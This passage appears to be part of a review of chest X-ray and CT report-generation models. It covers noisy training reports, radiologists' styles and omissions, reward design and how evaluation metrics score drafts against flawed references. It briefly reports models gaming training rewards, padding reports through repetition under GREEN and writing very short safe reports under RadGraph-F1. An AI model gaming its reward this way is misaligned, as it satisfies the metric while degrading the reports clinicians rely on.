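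*CliQ-RRG* (2026) shows this harm in report generation. It trained a chest X-ray model on MIMIC-CXR in stages, one of which used disease labels to teach the model which images and texts belong together. The experiment randomly corrupted some of these labels and measured RadGraph-F1, which scores how well the medical statements in a generated report match those in the radiologist's. Corrupting 10% of the labels lowered the score by roughly 3%, corrupting 20% lowered it by 10.5%, to 0.291, and corrupting 30% lowered it by about 21%, to 0.256. The labels contained many errors even before they were corrupted, because they came from a classifier with an F1 score of only 0.505. The archived reports used to score the models also have errors.

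### Random errors and errors a model can imitate

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compares the effects of random and predictable errors. The researchers trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels for science exam questions. When they made sure the strong model could reproduce the weak model's mistakes exactly, it ended up hardly better than the weak model. When they replaced these mistakes with the same number of random ones, the strong model became much more accurate than its labels. They also tried adding random errors to the predictable ones, and the strong model was about as accurate as the weak model had been without the added errors, because it averaged out the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

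Radiology archives almost certainly contain both random and predictable faults. A dropped "no" or a missed nodule late in a shift is close to random, since nothing on the image predicts it. But the habit of leaving an unchanged enlarged heart out of intensive care reports is predictable, because these patients' tubes and wires are visible on the X-ray. A model can easily learn to omit heart size whenever it detects a breathing tube, and training it on more of the same reports will not correct this.

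In another test, the researchers put the weak model's answer into the question, so that the strong model could copy it. The strong model then closed only 0.2% of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and its own potential, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Giving MAIRA-X the previous report may have a similar drawback, because the model could easily repeat whatever the previous radiologist overlooked.

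The strongest evidence from radiology comes from six NHS hospitals in England. In a 2024 study, researchers used software to extract labels for 37 findings from old chest X-ray reports and trained a network on about 1.7 million of the labelled images. They tested it on 1,427 X-rays that two radiologists had read independently, with a third to help settle disagreements. The network had significantly higher balanced accuracy than the original reports on 27 of the 37 findings and significantly lower on only one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of present findings detected and the share of absent findings ruled out.

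This fits the theory, but some of the advantage comes from the radiologists' habits rather than their mistakes. A finding that the original radiologist saw and left out counted as a miss. The average improvement was 13.3% over all findings but only 5.6% over the critical ones, which radiologists rarely omit on purpose, so the 5.6% probably better reflects what the network gained by averaging out real errors. A classifier also has an advantage over a model that writes reports, since its developers can set the threshold for each finding well below 50%.

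The classifiers Fytas and colleagues tested also agreed better with the image readers than with the reports. For consolidation, their average AUC was 0.77 against the readers and 0.71 against the reports; for lung opacity, it was 0.77 and 0.73–0.74. Averaging out individual radiologists' choices would produce this pattern, but so would excluding the uncertain cases.

*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) describes GazeX, a report-generation model trained on radiologists' eye movements and reasoning. The paper compares GazeX with individual radiologists, using a majority vote of the radiologists' reports as the standard, and concludes that the model can recover relevant findings that individuals overlook. But this standard favours a model that learns collective habits, because it leaves out any finding that most radiologists miss.

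### When errors cluster in hard cases

The digit experiments are reassuring partly because the researchers chose the wrong labels at random. Radiologists' misses concentrate in the same difficult images, because a small nodule behind the heart is much easier for everyone to miss than a large effusion. An average miss rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that every finding has a 20% chance of being missed.

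Suppose 80 of 100 effusions are easy and radiologists miss 5% of them, while the other 20 are hard and radiologists miss 80%. They miss 4 easy ones and 16 hard ones, for a total of 20. A model that always chooses the more likely option, reporting an effusion or omitting it, reports all 80 easy effusions and none of the hard ones, so it also misses 20. It avoids the radiologists' four careless mistakes but misses the four hard effusions that some of them caught. The model is therefore no better than the radiologists overall, even though their average miss rate is well below half, and it misses the findings for which a doctor would most want help.

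How often this happens depends on how many findings radiologists miss more than half the time, which average rates don't show. The average detection rate for lung nodules is 57%, only slightly above half, so radiologists probably miss a large share of nodules more often than they detect them. In the Mayo Clinic study, only one of three reviewers noticed the sign that a pneumothorax might be under pressure. If that is typical of how radiologists read such an image, a model that follows the majority would also leave the sign out.

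There is also evidence that many errors are random. The eye specialists who graded photographs of the retina for Guan and colleagues agreed with each other on only 55.4% of images. They agreed with their own earlier grades on 70.7%, so skill and difficulty can't fully determine the grades, since nearly 30% changed when the same specialist graded the same image again. But a majority vote doesn't always correct inconsistent readings. If a radiologist misses a certain kind of nodule 60% of the time, a majority vote over repeated readings will usually miss it too.

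The objection is weaker for a model that doesn't have to follow the majority. In the example, radiologists mention the hard effusions 20% of the time. If they report an effusion on only 2% of normal X-rays, a model trained on enough reports will give the hard cases a probability ten times as high as the normal ones. A threshold of 10% would separate them, but it would also cause more false alarms, because some X-rays with a 20% chance of a mention will show a harmless shadow that one radiologist in five mistakes for fluid.

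Report-generation models don't normally have such a threshold, and they can omit findings they could have reported. *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) includes a chest CT scan with four known findings. The researchers could recover all four from the image features inside a model that writes reports directly, but that model's report mentioned none. A model that first made a yes-or-no decision on each finding and then wrote the report included all four. The researchers picked this scan because it met these conditions, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

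Lower thresholds do not help when radiologists mention a finding no more often on X-rays that have it than on X-rays that don't. This is probably true of some early lung cancers, because radiologists may recognise them on the X-ray only after a CT scan has shown where to look. The X-ray reports then do not distinguish these patients from healthy ones, so a model can learn to find such cancers only from the CT scan or the later diagnosis.

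## Methods that separate style from findings or correct the training reports

A model trained on many radiologists' reports, with no record of who wrote each one, has to average over their habits. One remedy is to give the model the author's identity during training and when it generates reports.

### Telling the model whose style to write in

Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, tested this on whole-body PET scans, which use a radioactive tracer to find active tissue such as tumours. Their models wrote the impression from the findings section, without the images. Sixty-five physicians at the University of Wisconsin had dictated the reports, and 31,370 reports were used for training. Each training example included a token identifying the physician, so the model could link it to that physician's length,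 wording and choice of content. To get a draft in a physician's style, the user enters that physician's token.

Three physicians rated the best model's impressions alongside the originals, for 12 of their own reports and 12 of their colleagues'. On a scale where 5 means usable without changes, they gave their own dictated impressions 4.75, the model's impressions in their own style 4.08, and their colleagues' impressions 4.03. The last two scores are nearly equal, but compared with their own impressions, the physicians marked their colleagues' down for unnecessary content and poor organisation, and the model's for factual errors and unsuitable recommendations. Every model impression they rated was generated with an author code, so the ratings don't show how much the code helped.

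The code, a single token, can change clinical recommendations as well as style. In one example, a patient with lung cancer also had a nodule on the left adrenal gland. With Physician 1's code, the model recommended a special CT or MRI scan of the nodule, although Physician 1 had described it as stable and most likely benign. With Physician 2's code, the model wrote that the nodule "can be followed on future surveillance imaging".

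The method requires a record of who wrote each report, which hospitals have but public collections without signatures lack. A newly hired radiologist also has no code. When Tie and colleagues tested the model on 100 reports by 62 outside physicians, using the codes of three Wisconsin physicians, its word-overlap score fell by 29%. Given the code of a radiologist who often overlooks small effusions, the model will presumably reproduce the oversights along with the style. A hospital could avoid some of these problems by using the code of its most thorough author for every draft.

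### Separating the findings from the wording

*Style-Aware Radiology Report Generation with RadGraph and Few-Shot Prompting* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) splits report generation into two steps and uses example reports instead of a code to set the style.

1. Software reduces each MIMIC-CXR training report to a graph of body parts and observations, with links such as "located at" and "suggestive of". It then turns the graph into a short text, marking absent findings with "no" and uncertain ones with "maybe".
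2. An image model learns to predict this short text from the X-ray, so most of the radiologist's phrasing never enters its training.
3. GPT-3.5, a general language model, receives up to ten pairs of short texts and full reports by one radiologist, and writes up the new findings in the same manner.

Training on the short texts raised RadGraph F1, the score for matching medical statements, from 0.186 to 0.221 with the same network design. Increasing the number of examples from none to ten mainly changed the wording, raising the word-overlap score from 0.162 to 0.180 while RadGraph F1 stayed between 0.224 and 0.228. When GPT-3.5 worked from the graph of the radiologist's actual report instead of the image model's prediction, RadGraph F1 was 0.72. Most of the remaining error therefore came from reading the X-ray rather than writing the report.

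To test the imitation, four radiologists wrote reports in their usual style. Three physicians then reviewed 23 sets of four reports. Each set had three reports by one radiologist and one by the AI in that radiologist's style. The physicians picked out the AI report in 14 of 69 attempts, or 20%, when guessing would give 25%. The four reports in a set described different X-rays, so the test measured style, not accuracy.

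The graphs still come from the training reports, so an effusion that a radiologist left out is missing from the graph too, and the image model learns to leave it out. The split removes differences in language and layout, which were close to pure style, but not differences in completeness.

*STRIVE* (2026) takes a report's content from a structured record of the patient's findings and only its style from retrieved reports. It tells the writing model to include every positive finding, but also that most findings need no severity word. Severity can affect treatment, so this method can still lose some content when the model words the report.

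### Rewriting the archive into one format

Delbrouck and colleagues rewrote the training reports in a single style instead of teaching a model many styles. They gave GPT-4 the reports from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus and asked for findings as bullet points under eight fixed headings, such as "Pleura" and "Cardiovascular", and for an impression as a numbered list with the most important point first. They told GPT-4 not to add anything, refer to earlier examinations, or use a heading for an organ that the original did not mention. This produced 181,874 findings sections and 405,972 impressions for training.

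Five radiologists compared a sample with the original reports and changed 70% of the findings sections and 56% of the impressions, though many edits were small. Reports in the same format can still differ in what they include. In one case, GPT-4 had listed a clearing consolidation, an enlarged heart, a dialysis catheter and no pneumothorax, and the radiologist cut this to one sentence about the consolidation and some remaining oedema.

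Rewriting a report cannot add information missing from the original, such as turning "moderate effusion" into "4 cm". If the radiologist didn't mention the bones, the new report has no heading for them, and a model trained on it learns to omit them about as often as radiologists did. The intensive care radiologists in Aachen filled in a template while looking at the images, so they recorded details that no later rewriting could recover.

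Dropping comparisons can also remove findings. If a report says only that the heart is unchanged, removing the comparison leaves nothing about the heart. GPT-4 kept many comparisons despite the instruction to remove them. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained a model on the restructured reports without any earlier scans. Words such as "new" or "unchanged" appeared in 22.9% of the findings sections it wrote and 43.8% of the impressions. When they trained the model with earlier studies and other clinical context where available, then tested it without them, the rates fell to 10.7% for findings and 25.8% for impressions. These rates somewhat overstate the problem, because a word like "increased" doesn't always refer to an earlier scan.

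Kang and colleagues also added the context one piece at a time. For findings, the technique line, which records how the images were taken, brought by far the largest gain on the validation set (976 held-out studies). On the main test set, it helped about as much as adding further X-ray views. Adding the earlier studies after that helped only slightly on both sets. The technique line may help because Boston and Stanford word it differently, so the model could infer from it which hospital's habits to follow. It would then work as a rough author code, but the experiment did not test this.

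Restructured reports may also transfer better between hospitals, at least for findings. In Delbrouck and colleagues' tests on 1,300 X-rays from other US providers, three models' disease scores rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points for findings sections but fell by 13 to 18 points for impressions. Impressions may depend more on local convention, which a fixed layout does not remove.

### Fine-tuning on a style guide

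Li and colleagues, whose grouping of CheXpert Plus reports mostly reflected disease, also derived a written style guide from the reports. They gave a language model pairs of radiologists' reports, asked which stylistic features each pair shared, then merged similar answers and removed duplicates. The guide has rules on section order, vocabulary, active voice, brevity, confidentiality and unsupported speculation. They put it in MedGemma's instructions and fine-tuned the model on 25,245 pairs of X-rays and reports.

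Fine-tuning raised the model's BLEU-4 score on 2,000 new X-rays from 0.006 to 0.308. BLEU-4 measures how many of the four-word sequences in the generated report also occur in the radiologist's. The original model used different headings and phrases from the Stanford reports, so it would have scored low even where it read the X-rays correctly. The fine-tuned model produced the five sections that Li and colleagues had specified, in wording closer to Stanford's. They describe this as a gain in style, not accuracy, and they did not measure clinical content or radiologists' opinions.

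Even the effect on style may have little to do with the guide. The guide was identical in every training example, so it could not help the model tell one report from another. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 25,245 pairs might have taught the same format, but Li and colleagues did not train a model without the guide for comparison. The method is still attractive for a hospital that wants a house style, because people can read and edit a written guide but not an author code.

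### Finding and repairing errors before training

Methods that separate style from findings do not correct errors in the training reports. One remedy is to find the errors and then fix or drop the affected reports. Software that reads only the text can catch some of them, such as an abnormality described on the left in the findings and on the right in the impression.

Kim and colleagues confirmed 14 errors in 1,000 reports, but their system also raised 74 false alarms, and only two of the 14 errors were in chest X-ray reports. A simpler version of the system raised false alarms over dates in the header and small omissions in the patient's history. Another version compared sentences too literally and flagged statements that a radiologist would consider compatible. False alarms are a fairly small problem for training, because a developer with a large archive can discard nine reports in a hundred.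 The bigger limitation is that about 1% of reports contradict themselves, while 4–5% contain a discrepancy that another radiologist would consider important, and most of those reports are internally consistent.

Training data for error detectors has the same gap. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) paired 307 MIMIC-CXR reports with copies into which GPT-4 had inserted errors, and added 828 fully synthetic pairs. The errors included wrong negations, swapped sides, false statements about change, and transcription mistakes, but no missed findings. The paper treated the original reports as error-free, although some presumably contained errors.

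Catching a missed finding requires the image. *CorBenchX* (2025) tested nine models that take images and text on finding and correcting errors in chest X-ray reports, and concluded that they were not precise enough for clinical use. Further training with rewards improved detection by 38.3% over the baseline model but correction by only 5.2%, which suggests that correcting an error is much harder than detecting it.

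These studies measure how well software finds errors, but not whether a report-generation model learns more from the repaired reports. Repairing text errors alone would probably help little, because contradictions affect about one report in a hundred, and corrupting a tenth of the disease labels in the *CliQ-RRG* experiment did only slight harm.

### Rewarding whole reports

Ordinary training pushes a model towards each word the radiologist used. Reinforcement learning scores whole reports instead. In GRPO, a popular version, the model writes several reports for the same X-ray, a program scores each one, and training makes the reports that scored above the group's average more likely. If the program treats "hazy" and "patchy" as equivalent, the choice between them doesn't affect the score. But in most recent work, the program still scores reports by comparing them with the radiologist's.

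*SDR* (2026) describes a reward that converts the sentences of the generated report and the radiologist's report into lists of numbers and measures the distance between the two sets. This should make exact wording matter less, but a true finding that the radiologist left out still adds distance.

*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares four existing metrics as rewards, with reference reports from MIMIC-CXR. Rewarding three of them improved every metric in the test. Rewarding RadGraph F1 improved only RadGraph F1 and led to very short reports, presumably because the model learned to make a few safe statements and stop.

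*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose score against the reference reports fell because of style, even though its findings were correct. The model reported a left effusion and a right effusion in separate sentences when it should have summarized them as "bilateral".

Part of a reward can come from rules. In *DobicVLM* (2026), 30% of the reward is for correct headings, 30% for mentioning items on a list of anatomical terms, 5% for length, and 35% for overlap with the radiologist's impression. The anatomical list discourages habitual omission because mentioning more structures increases the reward. But this part of the reward depends only on whether a term appears, so a model that writes "cardiac silhouette normal" about an enlarged heart gets the same credit as one that describes it correctly.

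Report-generation models usually lack an adjustable threshold. As a substitute, *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) adds a control setting that lets the user trade precision (the share of reported findings that are correct) against recall (the share of actual findings that the model reports). A hospital worried about omissions could favour recall. The clinical reward presumably still depends on findings in the archived reports, in which case recall covers only findings that the radiologist mentioned.

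Other rewards use the image. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) describes a model that points to a region of the X-ray while it reasons. A separate network, BiomedCLIP, measures how well the model's text matches that region compared with random regions of the same size. BiomedCLIP learned from figures and captions in medical papers, so it adds information from outside the archive, but it is a general network and may not recognise subtle findings. The system's reward for clinical accuracy still uses the MIMIC-CXR report as the truth.

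*Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* (2025) uses text rewards first and then image-based rewards from a fixed expert model. If the expert was trained on labels from reports, the image-based rewards would not be fully independent of them, because they would repeat the reports' consistent omissions.

Checking the location of a finding can matter a lot. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, a model rewarded only for factual statements did worse than one given no reward, apparently because it could earn credit for a correct description attached to the wrong part of the image. Adding a reward for finding the right region fixed this.

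*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) also lists methods that use preference data from users or from the model itself. User preferences can settle questions of style, but they are a poor guide to missed findings unless the users look at the images. Preferences that the model generates have no outside check.

### A comparison of human, personalised and generic impressions

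Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, tested how much style matters to readers. They took 200 CT reports on cancer patients at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, 50 from each of four radiologists, and compared three impressions for each:

- the radiologist's original;
- one from a custom model by the company Rad AI, fine-tuned on two to five years of reports by each of the four radiologists;
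- one from GPT-4.1, a general model, which received detailed instructions but no example reports.

Both models worked from the findings, the reason for the scan and the scanning protocol, and not from the images. Ten doctors rated the impressions without knowing their source. The four original radiologists judged their own cases at least six months later, and three other radiologists and three oncologists judged 80 cases each. Phadke and colleagues give the differences between the shares of raters who preferred each impression, and the shares themselves follow if every rater chose exactly one:

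| Raters | Original | Custom model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists (200 choices) | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Other radiologists (240 choices) | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists (240 choices) | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

The radiologists clearly disliked the generic impressions because of their length. These averaged 75 words and six points, compared with 41 words and three points for the originals. On a three-point scale, both groups of radiologists scored the generic impressions about 1.3 for conciseness and the other impressions 2.7–2.8. All three sources scored between 2.80 and 2.88 for correctness, and the generic impressions scored highest for completeness.

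The oncologists, who use impressions to treat patients, showed no significant preference. They rated the generic impressions slightly clearer than the originals (2.92 against 2.79) and equally useful. With only three oncologists, the study could easily have missed a modest preference, or opposite preferences could have cancelled out. All groups rated the risk of harm as low for every source, but the study did not check what happened to the patients.

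Custom impressions were the shortest, at 34 words, and the original radiologists rated them slightly less complete than their own (2.74 against 2.87). A model can therefore leave out slightly more than the radiologists it imitates. This would happen if the model omitted whatever those radiologists mention less than half the time, though other explanations are possible.

The raters agreed well only on conciseness. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.67 for conciseness and 0.03 for correctness among the other radiologists, and −0.09 for clinical usefulness among the oncologists. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, which lowers alpha even when raters usually give the same score, so these figures probably exaggerate the disagreement.

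Rad AI sells the custom model and paid for the research and publication. According to the funding statement, the company had no role in interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript. However, Phadke, who works for Rad AI, wrote the first draft, and the five authors who did the statistics all listed Rad AI as an affiliation. Blinding protects the ratings to some extent. The choice of competitor matters more, since the study compared a model trained on these radiologists' own reports with a general model that had been given none of them. A fairer test of whether personalisation needs fine-tuning would have been to give GPT-4.1 a few example reports by each radiologist, as Yan and colleagues did with an older model.

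### When radiologists start from AI drafts

Phadke and colleagues could treat reports from 2023 and 2024 as human-written because the hospital had no AI tool for drafting impressions at the time. They note that such tools are now widely used. More archived reports will therefore begin as a model's draft that a radiologist edited and signed, and developers will train later models on them.

These reports will probably be more uniform. A generic drafting model would pull all radiologists towards one style, while a personalised one would keep the differences between radiologists but make each radiologist more consistent. Either would make reports easier to predict, which is useful if they had varied only in wording.

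Errors are the greater concern. Aidoc's preliminary figures suggest that radiologists who start from AI drafts make fewer important errors, so the average report may well improve. But different radiologists' errors are partly random, and a model trained on reports from thousands of radiologists can average them out. A drafting model tends to make the same mistake on every similar image, and radiologists will miss some of these mistakes when editing, just as senior radiologists may overlook omissions in a resident's draft.

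Suppose that radiologists working alone report a type of small effusion 80% of the time, and that the drafting model never mentions it. Radiologists who start from the draft add it 40% of the time. If half the reports in the archive started from drafts, 60% of the reports on such X-rays mention the effusion, and a new model trained on them will report it if it picks the likelier option. If four fifths started from drafts, the share falls to 48%, and the new model will leave the effusion out. Its drafts will then carry the omission into the next archive. The numbers are invented, but the tipping point exists whenever drafts lower the chance of a mention from above one half to below it.

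Hospitals could reduce this risk by storing each draft with the signed report. Where the radiologist changed the draft, developers would have a correction from someone who had looked at the images, which is better training material than either text alone. Where the two are identical, developers could give the report less weight, because the radiologist may have either agreed with the draft or failed to notice what was missing.

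## Scoring a model against one radiologist's report

Radiologists can't read thousands of drafts for every new version of a model, so developers score the drafts automatically against archived reports. The scores depend on how well the model read the X-ray, but also on how the original radiologist wrote and what they missed.

### How the metrics work

Suppose the radiologist wrote "Small right pleural effusion". One model writes "Small left pleural effusion", which puts the fluid on the wrong side. Another writes "Trace fluid in the right pleural space", which is correct but worded differently. The main types of metric would treat these drafts roughly as follows:

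| What the metric compares | "Small left pleural effusion" | "Trace fluid in the right pleural space" |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of neighbouring words (as in BLEU) | 1 of 3 match | 1 of 6 match |
| Reference words found in the same order (as in ROUGE-L) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Disease labels (as in CheXbert-F1) | Match | Match |
| Medical terms with exactly the same wording (as in RadGraph-F1) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
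| A language model's judgement (as in GREEN) | One error, score 0 | One match, score 1 |

BLEU and ROUGE count shared words, so they give a higher score to the draft that names the wrong lung. BLEU counts shared word sequences and penalises very short drafts. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. BERTScore converts words into lists of numbers and compares those, so "fluid" can partly match "effusion".

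CheXbert-F1 compares the medical content of two reports. CheXbert, a language model, marks which of 14 labels apply to each report, and the F1 score measures how well the two sets of labels agree. "Trace fluid" and "effusion" should get the same label, so wording matters less. But the labels don't include a finding's side or size, or the position of a catheter tip.

RadGraph-F1 keeps more detail because it compares the two reports as graphs, the format Yan and colleagues used for training. It scores the medical terms and the relations between them separately, then averages the two scores (*SLaVA-CXR*, 2024). Two terms match only if they have the same text and type, so a synonym counts as a miss. *RaTEScore* (2024) introduced a metric that instead compares the terms' numerical representations.

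*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* describes RadCliQ as a weighted sum of RadGraph-F1, BERTScore, BLEU and a similarity score based on CheXbert. According to *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation* (2023), it is meant to estimate how many errors radiologists would find in the draft, so a lower score is better. RadCliQ is the default metric on the ReXrank leaderboard.

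The newest metrics use a language model as the judge. GREEN's judge lists the findings that match and the clinically significant errors, in six categories. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives the formula:

> GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + significant errors)

CRIMSON's judge also considers the patient's context and gives more weight to serious findings. It ignores normal findings. Its scores run from −1 to 1.

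Judges of this kind agree with radiologists better than word counts do, but far from perfectly. *RadRef* (2026), which proposes a metric that needs no reference report, found that CRIMSON ranked pairs of reports as radiologists did in 76.9% of the cases without a tie, and GREEN in 73.9%. Models can also exploit these judges. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which reports grew up to two and a half times longer, mostly through repetition, when GREEN was used as a training reward.

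The choice of metric can decide which model looks best. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) scored 24 models with eight metrics in *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*. On the Indiana collection, MoERad-IU came first on five metrics, including BLEU, RadGraph-F1 and RadCliQ. But it tied for ninth on GREEN and came eighth on FineRadScore, which uses a language model to find the lines that need correcting. Scores also depend heavily on how many test patients are healthy. On the 10,000 studies from 67 American sites, MAIRA-2 wrote reports without a significant error for 92% of normal studies and 42% of abnormal ones.

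### Changing only the style of the reference

Two models' scores can differ because one reads X-rays better or because its style is closer to the radiologist's. To separate these causes, Jeong and colleagues kept the models' drafts unchanged and rewrote the reference reports.

OpenAI's o3 model rewrote each reference report by changing one aspect of style at a time, such as the layout or the number of normal findings. If a second call to o3 rejected a rewrite, the model tried again, up to five times. Each reference had up to 12 alternatives.

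The 13 radiologists who checked a sample of the rewrites found very few that would change a doctor's decisions. They also rated how realistic each report was. In 92.7% of the 480 pairs, the rewrite was rated at least as realistic as the original. Moving content between the findings and the impression lowered the ratings slightly. The raters were unanimous on only 59% of individual reports, so "realistic" is a fairly loose standard.

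Nine openly available models then wrote findings sections for 13,533 studies: 10,000 from ReXGradient-160K, 2,882 from MIMIC-CXR, 590 from the Indiana collection and 61 from CheXpert Plus. The models received the current images and clinical context but no earlier examinations. Jeong and colleagues used nine metrics to score every draft against the original reference and each alternative.

To compare metrics that have different scales, they first calculated how much each rewrite changed a model's average score on each dataset. They divided this change by the standard deviation of the original average scores across all 36 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows the interquartile range of the changes, which is the width of the band that holds the middle half of them:

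| Metric | Average over the 12 kinds of rewrite | Largest for any one kind |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| RaTEScore | 0.38 | 1.44 |
| RadCliQ | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.74 | 1.54 |

This range would be zero if a rewrite lowered every model's score by the same amount. A wide range means that the rewrite helped some models and hurt others, which can change their ranking. The standard deviation also includes differences between datasets, so the changes are probably even larger relative to the gaps between models on a single dataset.

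CRIMSON was the most stable of these metrics, partly because it excludes normal findings, the part of a report that radiologists shorten most freely. Its score still changed noticeably when the rewrite cut normal findings or moved content between sections. The effect of moving content is partly an artefact, because the experiment scored only the findings section and left out anything moved to the impression.

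In one case from the Indiana collection, the radiologist reported a stable granuloma in the left lung and several normal findings. The model CheXagent missed the granuloma but correctly wrote that there were no other abnormalities around the lungs. Its GREEN score against the original reference was 0.833, which is what five matches and one error would give. The alternative reference summarised the normal findings in a more general phrase. GREEN's judge no longer counted them as matches, and the score fell to 0.

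Neither score describes the draft well. A score of 0.833 is too high for a report that missed the only abnormality mentioned, and 0 is too low for one that missed a harmless scar but got everything else right. The model's draft was identical both times, so the scores differ only because the references do, and a radiologist could have written either reference.

The style of the references also changed which model ranked first. By RadCliQ score on MIMIC-CXR, Libra ranked first and CheXOne third. When the references were rewritten to cover normal findings only briefly, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second. Across all 12 kinds of rewrite, CheXOne was significantly better than Libra in six, the two tied in four, and Libra stayed ahead in two. Libra was trained mainly on MIMIC-CXR, so the original references matched the style of most of its training data, which may explain part of its lead.

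Some radiologists describe the heart and the mediastinum (the centre of the chest) separately, while others write "normal cardiomediastinal silhouette". MedVersa uses the combined word in 59.6% of its reports on ReXGradient-160K, and MedGemma in 0.7%. When the references switched to the combined form, MedVersa's score improved by 0.07 and MedGemma's fell by 0.13, although neither model's ability to read X-rays had changed.

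Under every metric, some rankings changed, but few of the reversals for CRIMSON and CheXbert-F1 were statistically significant. Rewriting reports along several axes at once, which is closer to how real radiologists differ, changed the rankings more.

Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring models against several equivalent references and reporting how much the results vary. A hospital that plans to use a model should choose references in its own style, since it may want the model to follow local conventions. A test of detailed findings needs detailed references, because a short reference cannot confirm that a nodule is in the anterior segment of the right upper lobe.

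All the alternatives in the experiment came from one language model, o3, and real colleagues may differ in ways it does not imitate. The versions of GREEN and CRIMSON used also ran on fairly small language models, and larger ones might be more or less stable as judges.

### Tests from six countries and on CT

*ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reached a similar result with 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR and then inserted a few errors to imitate the output of an imperfect model. The researchers scored each faulty report against the original and against the restyled version.

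At every hospital, six of the seven metrics gave better scores when the styles matched. The exception was FineRadScore with GPT-4 as the judge. But the test exaggerates the effect of style. GPT-4 had instructions to leave most lines of the restyled report unchanged when it inserted errors, so the faulty report was nearly a copy of the restyled reference. Two independent reports in the same style would share much less text.

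Two physicians also counted the errors in the faulty reports. With the original references, FineRadScore's correlation with their counts ranged from 0.34 to 0.60 across the hospitals. RadCliQ's ranged from −0.25 to 0.19, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship with 40 reports per hospital. Restyling the references improved FineRadScore's correlation at five of the six hospitals. FineRadScore may have had an advantage, though, since GPT-4 both inserted the errors and looked for them.

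BLEU's correlation was negative everywhere, so reports with more errors tended to score better. Report length may explain this. GPT-4 has more lines to alter in a long report, so the physicians, who counted total errors, could find more of them even though most of the text still matched the reference.

CT reports are longer and contain more measurements than chest X-ray reports, so metrics developed for chest X-rays may not carry over. Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) tested eight metrics on chest CT reports from seven models in *CTest-Metric*. Unlike Jeong and colleagues, they used a language model to rephrase the generated reports and left the references unchanged. Scores on the word-based metrics fell by 1% to 49%, while changes in RadGraph-F1 ranged from −42% to +69%. GREEN and CRG, a metric based on disease labels, changed least.

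The researchers also inserted errors into the radiologists' reports and scored the altered reports against the originals. When they inserted multiple errors, BERTScore fell by only about 0.02, while RadGraph-F1 fell by 0.40 and GREEN by 0.61. Clinical experts then rated 175 reports on which the metrics had disagreed most. GREEN's correlation with the ratings was 0.70, RadGraph-F1's was 0.53, the word-based metrics' were between 0.26 and 0.35, and CRG's was negative.

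CRG illustrates why stability alone is not enough, since a metric that gave every report the same score would be perfectly stable but useless. CRIMSON's result in the rewriting experiment is more encouraging because CRIMSON also agrees fairly well with radiologists. The correlations from the CT study may not hold for ordinary reports, because the study had only two reviewers and the correlations cover only cases on which metrics conflict.

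### When the reference is wrong

Better metrics can reduce the effect of style, but even a perfect comparison of two texts would penalize a model for disagreeing with the reference report when the report is wrong.

Suppose the patients in a test set have 1,000 findings. The reference reports record 900 of them, miss 100, and contain 50 findings that aren't there. They make 950 statements in total. The F1 score for any other set of reports is:

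> F1 = 2 × statements shared with the reference ÷ (statements in the reports + statements in the reference)

A perfect model reports all 1,000 findings and nothing else. Of these, 900 also appear in the reference report, which lists 950 findings, so the model's F1 is 1,800 ÷ 1,950, or 0.92.

Suppose a second radiologist reads the same X-rays and makes the same number of errors, independently of the first. This radiologist also records 900 true findings, but only 810 of them (90% of 900) are in the reference. If the two share no false findings, the F1 is 1,620 ÷ 1,900, or 0.85.

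| Reports | F1 against the truth | F1 against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Second radiologist | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Copy of the reference | 0.92 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score higher than the agreement between two radiologists, which researchers sometimes treat as the best score a model could reach. The two radiologists disagree wherever either one is wrong, whereas a perfect model disagrees with the reference only where the reference is wrong. In this example the radiologists' agreement is 0.85, but a model that scores 0.88 can still improve.

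An accurate model can score at most 0.92, the reference's own F1 against the truth. A model can score higher only by repeating the reference's errors, which it can't do if they are random, because nothing in the image predicts them. Random errors lower every model's score but rarely change the ranking, and a larger test set makes the ranking more reliable.

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 misses and 30 of the 50 false findings come from habits that everyone in the department has, and that a model trained on the department's reports has learned these habits perfectly and makes no other errors. It reports 920 true findings and 30 false ones, and 930 of these also appear in the reference.

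| Reports | F1 against the truth | F1 against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Second radiologist with the same habits | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Model that has learned the habits | 0.94 | 0.98 |

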